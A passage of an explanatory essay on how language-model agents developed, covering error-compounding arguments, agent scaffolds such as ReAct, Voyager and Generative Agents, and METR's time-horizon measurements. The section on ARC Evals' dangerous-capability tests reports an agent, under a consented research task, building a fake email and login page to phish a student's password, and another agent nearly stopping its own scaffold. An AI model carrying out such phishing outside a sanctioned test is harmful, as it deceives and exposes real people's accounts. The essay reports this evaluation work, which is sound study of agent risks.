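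*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reproduced this result as evidence that transformers are bad at combining steps in ways they haven't seen before. The essay was generally sceptical of scaling. It argued that transformers mostly interpolate between their training examples, and suggested that a different design would probably soon overtake them. Yet it listed chaining among the problems that seemed solvable. It proposed using ordinary software to detect when a request needs a chain of steps and handle the chaining. For the Codex test, such software could request one operation at a time and join the resulting lines of code.

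That would probably work well for the test, where the instruction lists the steps. It would help less with tasks like finding out why a website is slow, where each step depends on the result of the last. But Codex had to write its whole program without running it, whereas a programmer would try the program on "Every Green Tree", see the stray "e" and fix it. The test therefore measures how well a model combines instructions in a single attempt, which is only part of what an agent does.

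### Small errors over many steps

Even a system that handles each step well has many chances to fail on a long task. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the system gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the system completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. This probability falls to one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is about 69 steps for *p* = 0.99 and about 693 steps for *p* = 0.999.

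| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

LeCun applied this formula to single tokens. If each token has probability *e* of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. In his Harvard slides, he concluded that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it, "are doomed", and that the problem can't be fixed "without a major redesign". This is the stronger form of the doubt about many-step action, because it rules out repairs that keep the basic design. He proposed instead a system that has persistent memory and a model of the world, and that searches for actions whose predicted results meet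 an objective. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated his claim in September 2025, after models had improved.

The same formula can support a much more optimistic conclusion. When errors are rare, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69/*e*, so halving the error rate doubles that length. A commenter called Razied, who defended LeCun in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, objected that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat and would "merely" double the length. But raising reliability from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the run ten times as long. If developers halved the error rate every year, task length would grow exponentially.

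Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and points out that it relies on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and the system never recovers from an error.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. If errors are not independent, the formula can be far off. Suppose a system never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is 99% per step, so the formula predicts that it will complete 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks, but it would actually complete about half of them.

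There is some reason to think that real tasks vary in this way. Under the formula, the length of task a system completes half the time is 6.6 times the length it completes 90% of the time, whatever the value of *p*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* covers software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time on such tasks that take a person years or decades, but 90% of the time only on those that take hours or days. A gap that wide doesn't fit a constant risk of failure per step. These figures are a forecast, though, and a later section covers measured task lengths.

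The assumption that errors are permanent probably matters most. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model in which a system that has gone off track has a chance *r* of recovering at each step. Over a long run, the probability of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With an error rate of 1% and a 20% chance of recovery, this is 95%, while the original formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 steps. Miranda treats the choice between the two models as a question for experiments. The answer should differ between tasks, because some errors can be corrected, such as a bug in a program, and others can't, such as an email sent by mistake.

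Checking each step also helps. Suppose a system gets 90% of steps right, and software detects every failure and allows up to three attempts at each step. If the attempts are independent, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the length of task the system can complete half the time rises from about 7 steps to about 693. Real checks miss some mistakes, and a model may make the same mistake on all three attempts, so the actual gain would be smaller.

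Written-out reasoning is direct evidence that models can recover from errors. One critic of LeCun pointed out that a model can write down a wrong estimate, then revise it and finish with the right answer. The chance of a wrong final answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't establish how often a model will notice its mistakes in a task with thousands of steps.

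Razied had a better version of the argument, which doesn't assume that errors are permanent. A pretrained model learned from text written by people. As it generates a long text, more and more of its input is its own writing, which differs slightly from what people write. If it wrongly writes during a chess game that a player has captured the queen, it continues as if this were true, and its later moves make even less sense. Chess books rarely contain such a mistake followed by a correction, so the model has had little chance to learn how to recover. Razied tested GPT-4 against a chess program, and it made 24 moves before it lost track of the board and offered three illegal ones. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had lost track much sooner.

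Razied supported this with a calculation. Let τ be the average gap, per token, between how typical the model's text and a person's text are of human writing. Over *n* tokens, the model's text becomes less probable as human writing by a factor of about *e*^(−*n*τ), where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* answered that almost any two processes that differ will drift apart like this over a long sequence. A text can be very unlike anything a person would have written and still be correct, so what matters is whether each next step makes sense. Razied largely agreed, and said "doomed" was a much stronger word than the argument justified.

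Razied also limited the argument to systems that learn purely by imitation. A model could stay coherent for a long time if it had trained on enough of its own mistakes together with good corrections, but Razied thought such a dataset would have to be many times larger than the internet. Reinforcement learning is another way to get this experience, because it scores the model on its own output, including its mistakes and recoveries. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that pretraining alone will produce reliable long-running agents, but it only weakly supports the claim that such agents need a new kind of network.

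### The cost of training on long tasks

Reinforcement learning solves the problem only if developers can afford enough of it. In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra estimated when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned that many of her numbers could still change.

An important quantity in her estimate is the effective horizon length, which is how long a model has to run, on average, before its developers can tell whether a small change to its weights made it better or worse. In pretraining they can tell almost immediately, because each predicted token can be checked against the correct one. If an agent runs a shop for a month and gets a single score at the end, the effective horizon could be as long as a month.

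Cotra hypothesized that training compute, the total calculation used in training, is roughly the product of three numbers: the compute needed to run the model for one second, the effective horizon in seconds, and the number of examples the model needs. If the other two stay the same, lengthening the horizon from one second to one hour multiplies training compute by 3,600. She thought that the ability to learn new skills quickly might need a long horizon. To train it directly, developers would have a model master many unfamiliar skills from scratch, such as a hard video game or a new type of mathematics, and each attempt would count as only one example. Partly for this reason, her median estimate of the effective horizon for transformative AI was several hours.

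Theory gives some support for the idea that the total training needed rises in proportion to a task's length, and suggests that it needn't rise much faster. Ruosong Wang (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, studied problems small enough to list every situation and action in a table. Wang showed that the number of practice runs need only grow with the logarithm of the task's length, provided that the total reward for a run stays between 0 and 1. This disproved a conjecture that the number must grow as a power of the length. Each run still takes longer when the task is longer, so total training rises slightly faster than in proportion to length. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which face far more situations than any table could list.

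Hilton and colleagues tested the effect of task length on small networks in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They studied how the best network size grows with available compute, which follows a power law. According to *Elastic Horizon* (2026), they found that a longer horizon changes the coefficient of this law but not its exponent, so on a log-log plot the line shifts but keeps the same slope. This fits Cotra's decision to treat the horizon as a multiplier, though it doesn't alone show that a task ten times as long needs ten times as much compute.

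The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A programming job might take a week, but if the program has to pass a new test every hour, the model's developers get useful feedback every hour. They can also train the model on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to longer ones, as Ngo expected goals to do.

Cotra moved in this direction herself. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040. One reason was that she now thought a less capable AI might be enough, if it could automate most of the work of AI research and so speed up everything else. Much of that work is programming and experiments that people can divide into short pieces, so a model trained mainly on short tasks might be able to do it.

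She wrote that in the two years since her report she had seen little evidence that developers could train models to learn long, complex skills for much less than she had assumed. She therefore kept her hypothesis about the cost, but it mattered less in her revision because she no longer assumed that developers had to meet that cost before AI could have a large effect.

The budget also grew faster than she had expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of her forecast, reports that she underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as spending and hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's total research compute and the length of task its models could complete grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. That is roughly what we would expect if longer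 tasks need proportionally more compute. But the compute figure covers all of the company's research, not the training of any one model, and algorithms, data and scaffolds were improving over the same years. If compute was the main cause, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in task length.

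## The first agents built around language models

Many people who doubted that scaling would be enough expected developers to add agency some other way, but few described in detail how this could work. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, did so in a 2020 essay. He agreed that GPT-3 could not remember past interactions or follow goals, but explained how ordinary software could add both abilities. In 2022 and 2023, several groups built agents that had most of the parts he described.

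### Gao's design

Like Branwen in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gao thought that better prediction would eventually require a better understanding of logic and the world. He concluded that a program could use a good enough language model as a model of the world, by giving it a description of a situation and having it predict what happens next.

In Gao's design, the agent's goal is a sentence, such as an instruction to get as many paperclips as possible. A program prompts the model for a list of things the agent could do now, and then for what each one would lead to, such as how many paperclips the agent would have after spending $100 on the cheapest ones on eBay. The program extends these imagined sequences several steps ahead, much as a chess program examines lines of play, and chooses the action with the best average result. Gao used this method, called Monte Carlo tree search, because he didn't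 expect a model to give the best action if simply prompted for it, since it couldn't consider enough possibilities at once.

The chosen action may be as vague as finding the cheapest way to buy paperclips, so the model splits it into sub-goals and translates these into code, keypresses or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Other software turns the results, such as a web page or a camera image, into text. The model summarises the important parts and adds them to a running description of the agent's situation, which is the agent's memory. The model shortens this description from time to time to make room.

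Gao called the design a thought experiment because GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting the results of actions. He expected larger models to improve at this, but admitted that it was his most doubtful assumption. He therefore accepted the weaker form of the doubt, that a bigger network wouldn't supply goals and memory, but rejected the stronger form. He relied on scaling for competent action over many steps.

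### The agent loop

Most agents since 2022 have used a simpler procedure than Gao's. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe a typical version. They worked at ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their scaffold repeats these steps:

1. It sends the model a prompt that contains the goal and a list of the actions available.
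2. The model writes some reasoning if that is useful, followed by one action in an agreed format.
3. The scaffold finds the action in the model's output and carries it out, for example by running a shell command or opening a web page.
4. It adds the reasoning, the action and the result to the end of the prompt.
5. It sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle starts again.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer, or when a person or a preset limit stops it. The model can save notes at any point, since writing to a file is one of its actions.

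The easiest task in the ARC Evals study was to find the password for an email address on a computer. In an invented example of a run, the first prompt gives the address, ana@example.org, and explains how to run commands. The model reasons that the address probably appears in a file and writes a command to search for it. The scaffold runs the search, which finds one line, "ana@example.org: moved to vault.txt", and adds that line to the prompt. On the second call, the model writes a command that saves "password is in vault.txt" to a notes file. On the third, it writes a command to display vault.txt, and the scaffold adds the contents to the prompt. On the fourth, it returns the password.

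The model's weights were the same in all four calls. The goal lasted because it was at the top of every prompt, and the model could use the search result because the scaffold had added it to the prompt. The note made no difference in such a short run, but it could matter after several hundred steps, when the record no longer fits in the context window. The simplest ARC Evals agent used a version of GPT-4 with a window of about 32,000 tokens, 16 times the size of GPT-3's. When the window was full, the scaffold dropped the earliest actions, so the agent lost anything it had not written to a file.

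### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed how useful mixing reasoning with actions could be. Researchers already knew that models answered hard questions better if they wrote out their reasoning, and some had used models to choose actions. ReAct combines the two by treating a thought as one more kind of action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it becomes part of the text that the next action depends on.

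The researchers used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without changing the weights. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, where a typical task is to find a sheet of paper and examine it under a desk lamp. A game can have over 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. With two worked examples in the prompt, PaLM completed 71% of 134 new games. When the researchers removed the thoughts from the examples, the best result was 45%, and the model often lost track of what it had already done. An older system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task completed 37%.

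The 71% comes from the best of six prompts, which differed only in which worked examples they contained and in what order. The worst prompt scored 48%. ReAct also did better on a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million products, where it bought an item that met every requirement in 40% of cases, compared with 30% without thoughts and 60% for human experts.

On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 27%, slightly below the 29% for written reasoning without actions. In samples of the wrong answers, invented facts explained 56% of the failures when the model could only reason, and none when it could also look things up. But faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and the model commonly got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

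A later study, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributes ReAct's results on tasks like ALFWorld mainly to worked examples that closely resembled the task, not to mixing reasoning with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. ReAct is therefore good evidence that a model with fixed weights can get through dozens of steps in a familiar kind of task, but weaker evidence of a general ability to plan. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, still presents ReAct as a general way to combine reasoning and action.

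### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

In spring 2023, agents spread beyond research groups. Significant Gravitas released Auto-GPT as a free download on 30 March, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed in a goal, and the program wrote every further prompt itself. IT World Canada listed its other features as internet access, short-term and long-term memory, file storage, and summaries written by GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI three days after Auto-GPT. It used a language model to work through a list of tasks, add new ones and put them in order.

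Auto-GPT split the user's goal into sub-goals and pursued them in a loop like ReAct's. It resembled the program in Veedrac's paperclip story, which also kept its goal in ordinary software and prompted a model for the rest. Both programs showed that building an agent took little more than access to a good model and some ordinary code, but neither came with evidence of how often it succeeded. Auto-GPT's download page called it experimental and warned that the development version might often be broken.

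### Generative Agents

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, focused on memory. They ran a small simulated town of 25 characters, all controlled by GPT-3.5, for two days of game time. Each character began with a one-paragraph description. The software then recorded everything the character did or noticed as a list of timestamped sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty".

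This list soon became too long for the context window. Gao's solution would have been a summary, and the researchers tried one. When they asked a café worker called Isabella what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences led to a vague answer about collaboration and cleanliness. They therefore kept the full record, and had the software select the memories that mattered for the current situation. Each memory's score is the sum of three numbers:

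score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so it is about 0.89 after a day. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10; it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The software rescales all three scores from 0 to 1, adds them, and includes the highest-scoring memories that fit in the prompt.

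Suppose someone asks Isabella about her plans for a party. Her memory of noticing the empty refrigerator a minute ago might get 1 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.2. A conversation yesterday about the party might get 0.4, 0.6 and 1, a total of 2.0. The conversation would therefore take priority even though it is older.

The software also used this record for reflection and planning. Two or three times a day, it had the model draw general conclusions, called reflections, from recent memories. Without reflections, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he ran into most often, although they barely knew each other, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. The model also planned each day in advance, first in five to eight blocks and then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00,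 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was plausible at each of those times.

To test these parts, the researchers interviewed the characters at the end of the two days, using the full system and versions with parts switched off. One hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings, where higher is better.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
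|---|---|
| Full system | 29.9 |
| No reflections | 26.9 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.6 |
| Crowdworkers playing the character | 23.0 |
| No reflections, plans or observations | 21.2 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. Access to the plain record of observations accounts for about half the gap between the worst and best versions. However, the raters judged whether a character's answers were believable, which is an easier standard to meet than finishing a job.

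The party also gives some evidence about goals. At the start, the researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café. She invited guests and decorated the café. By the end, 12 other characters had heard about the party, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four had said they were interested but never put the party into their plans for the day. So an intention given at the start could last two days, but one picked up in conversation often didn't. Isabella's interests also drifted as other characters kept suggesting ideas such as a Shakespeare reading. She rarely refused, and she later described herself as very interested in literature.

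Retrieval sometimes failed in odd ways. A character called Tom remembered that he was going to discuss the local election with Isabella at the party, but was not sure there was a party.

### Voyager

A record of events helps a character stay consistent, but an agent that improves with practice must also store the skills it learns. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built such an agent for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. GPT-4 received the state of the game as text and controlled the character by writing short programs.

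Voyager's overall goal, to discover as many different things as possible, was part of its prompt. GPT-4 proposed each task based on what the character was carrying, what was nearby and which tasks had succeeded or failed. It then wrote a program for the task, which the software ran, returning any error messages to GPT-4 for another attempt. In one case, GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe and received an error because Minecraft has no such item. It changed the program to make a wooden axe. A separate call to GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

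If the check succeeded, the software saved the program and a description of it in a skill library. For each new task, it retrieved the five programs whose descriptions fitted best, and GPT-4 could build on them. GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything Voyager learned was stored in this library and in its list of completed tasks.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. Removing the skill library made its progress level off in the later stages. Without the separate check for success, it found 73% fewer items, and with tasks in random order it found 93% fewer. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did, which supports Gao's view that the design would depend on better models.

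The researchers then placed each agent in a new Minecraft world with nothing in its inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. They allowed three attempts at each task and up to 50 rounds per attempt.

| Agent | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Voyager | 12 |
| Voyager without its skill library | 11 |
| Auto-GPT with Voyager's skill library | 4 |
| Auto-GPT | 0 |
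| ReAct | 0 |

The skill library improved Voyager's speed more than its success rate. Voyager averaged 18 to 21 rounds per task with the library and 26 to 36 without it. Auto-GPT also used GPT-4 and received the same error messages, so its poor result probably came largely from having no separate check for success. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where detecting failures and retrying greatly increased the length of task a system could complete.

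These results have limits. Twelve attempts is a small number, and the researchers had to adapt Auto-GPT and ReAct to Minecraft themselves. Voyager also used ready-made commands for moving and mining, so it did not have to see or steer. It shows that an agent can keep new skills without changing its weights. But because GPT-4's training text presumably included a lot about Minecraft, Voyager doesn't resolve Byrnes's doubt about whether a model can build on concepts that were not in that text.

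### What became of Gao's parts

Most of Gao's design reappeared in these agents, though the memory differed and the tree search was missing.

| Gao's design | Agents of 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|
| Goal stated in text | Used in all of them, as a task, an overall aim or a character's intention |
| Summary as memory | Auto-GPT wrote summaries; Generative Agents retrieved single memories; Voyager stored programs |
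| Tree search over predicted results | Used in none of them; they took an action and observed the real result |
| Sub-goals | Auto-GPT's sub-goals, the daily plans in Generative Agents, Voyager's tasks |
| Text turned into commands | Shell commands in the ARC Evals agents, programs in Voyager |

Gao's agent would have predicted the results of many actions before taking one. The first agents built around language models instead acted and then looked at the result, which takes less computation and works even if the model's predictions are poor. But their mistakes have real effects, which do little harm in a game but could do a lot in someone's email account. These agents also seldom compared alternative plans, so they would score lower than Gao's design on planning, one of Ngo's six traits.

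A demonstration can prove that a part can be added to a model and do something useful. By the middle of 2023, Voyager had shown that a model with fixed weights could reuse what it had worked out earlier, by saving programs in a folder. But a demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, because its builders choose the setting and need only a few successful runs. Voyager made a diamond tool in only one of three runs, and the characters in the simulated town had no job that they could fail at. Measuring reliability requires a fixed set of tasks and a count of the failures.

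### Scores on the first tests

Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to four agents, three based on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The tasks ranged from the password search to renting a server and setting up a language model on it. The agents completed 9 of 48 runs and partly completed 3 more. All four found the password, but none completed any of the eight hardest tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

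The agents often produced sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, then failed when something went wrong. They blamed the wrong cause for an error, invented results, or repeated a command that had already failed. One agent got stuck repeating itself this way in more than half of the tasks it didn't complete. LeCun's assumption that a system never recovers from an error was therefore fairly accurate for these agents on hard tasks, though they recovered from some mistakes, especially when the error message was informative.

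One long run supported some of the three doubts more than others. With a student's consent, the researchers told an agent to obtain the student's Harvard password using a fake email, which they would intercept. The agent delegated the background research to a copy of itself but didn't mention that the student was at Harvard, so the copy researched someone else with the same name. The agent then drafted an email based on the wrong person, made an unconvincing login page and got stuck signing up for web hosting. After more than 100 actions it was still working on its assigned task, so it had not lost its goal. It failed because it left out information the copy needed and could not notice or repair its mistakes.

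Another agent had to make sure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. To test its solution, it wrote a command to stop the scaffold. The researchers had put only a dummy scaffold on that computer; otherwise the agent would have shut itself down. This suggests that agents built on GPT-3's successors still shared its weakness on self-awareness, another of Ngo's traits.

Kinniment and colleagues warned against reading the results as a limit on what the models could do. Their scaffolds were simple, and they had not trained the models for these tasks. They also found that the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version. For these reasons, they thought agents could improve quickly.

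*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) was a larger test with similar results. It contains 466 questions that are easy to understand but take several steps to answer, such as finding the number of patients in a particular clinical trial on a government website. People answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15%, even though the researchers chose suitable tools for it by hand. GPT-4's score fell as the questions required more steps, from at most 30% on the easiest, which take a person up to about five steps, to zero on the hardest, which can take any number.

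Auto-GPT, which chose its own tools, did worse. *Eliza* (2025), a paper about a later agent, reports that Auto-GPT scored 15% on the easiest questions, 0.6% on the middle group and zero on the hardest. GPT-4 without tools scored 10%, 1.9% and zero. Auto-GPT's loop, memory and internet access therefore helped slightly with short questions and not at all with longer ones. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way Auto-GPT called GPT-4 was partly to blame.

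Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 real problems from 12 software projects and had models write changes to the code to fix them. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. A search program picked out some files, and the model had to write the whole fix in one attempt without running anything. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the models worked as agents, though people sometimes take it that way.

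The SWE-bench result is more informative about memory. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, far more than would fit in any model's context window. When the researchers raised the limit on retrieved code from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, the search found 51% of the relevant files, up from 30%, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. When they gave it only the lines that needed changing and a few lines around them, it solved 5.9% of the tasks. The model could not always use the information in its context window, which is a problem for any agent whose prompt grows with every step.

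All these scores are out of date. By October 2025, the best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI no longer considered SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the coding test, a useful measure, partly because models had seen some of its problems during training.

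## Measured growth in the length of tasks AI can finish

Tests such as GAIA and SWE-bench each have their own scale, so it isn't useful to compare their scores. In March 2025, researchers at METR, the organisation behind the 12-task test of 2023, proposed a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They arranged tasks by how long a skilled person takes to do them, then worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. They called this length the model's time horizon. Ngo had earlier proposed a similar way to measure general AI.

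METR's graph became famous. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople posted it constantly, often to suggest that AI could soon replace a large share of office workers. Its relevance to the doubts of 2020 to 2022 is narrower, as the most direct measurement of whether agents can complete a long series of actions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The original set had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single decisions that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours and cover programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The other seven are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. Software scores every answer.

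| Time for a skilled person | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing share trades run 30 times faster |

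The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as 60 minutes long. If there is no successful time, a researcher estimates one.
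2. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. A program fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. The researchers read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% if they want a stricter standard.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People often failed too, succeeding in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the tasks longer than a minute.

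The curve is a logistic function. If *t* is the task's length and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *b* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The program chooses the *h* and *b* that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones, so that twenty versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

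Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.4 and the success rate is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. The exact 80% horizon is the solution to 0.7 · log₂(60/*t*) = ln 4, which is *t* = 15.2 minutes. The same agent would complete 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The gap matters to anyone relying on an agent, because the agent is expected to fail half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

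A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can include some tasks the model always completes and others it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore came from particular tasks it couldn't do, rather than from chance.

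### From two seconds to 27 hours

METR has estimated horizons for models going back to 2019.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
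| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

The rows don't all come from the same tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The 27 hours, which is between three and four eight-hour working days, comes from a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced that set on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's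 Worth of Human Work*, relays a more generous description from the technology news site The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

The early rows are poor evidence about agency. GPT-3 could finish only tasks that take a few seconds, such as choosing a file from a list, and Kwa and colleagues note that tasks under a minute require no agency. GPT-3's nine-second result therefore measures how much it knew about software work. Evidence about action over many steps begins with GPT-4, the model behind Auto-GPT and Voyager. Task length grew from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 27 hours in less than four years, an increase of about 460 times. This probably understates the growth, because the later tasks are harder.

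Kwa and colleagues attributed the improvement up to 2025 mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting to their mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. The agents of 2023 lacked this ability to adapt when they repeated a command that had already failed. On software tasks, the measured growth is strong evidence against LeCun's claim that only a major redesign could fix compounding errors.

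### How fast the horizon doubles

In the original study, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. The 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon across models, but it doubled at almost the same rate.

Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only about a quarter of that, so he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without a very large jump.

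The enlarged task set gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days for the original set. For models since 2024, the enlarged set gave 89 days. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about 10 times in a year, compared with about 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months.

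The faster growth also makes forecasts much earlier. Extending the seven-month trend, Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon instead starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in the second half of 2027. This is an extrapolation, and growth could slow. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, which calculated a similar rate early in 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and couldn't keep growing faster than the rest. The November measurement shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

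The same proportional increase in time horizon may represent different amounts of progress, depending on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises nearly as METR's curve assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

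The growth the graph shows between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place on the easy stretch, so it probably overstates how much the models improved. Growth from 2025 onwards was faster, even though it took place on the harder stretch.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

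### Cotra's forecast for 2026

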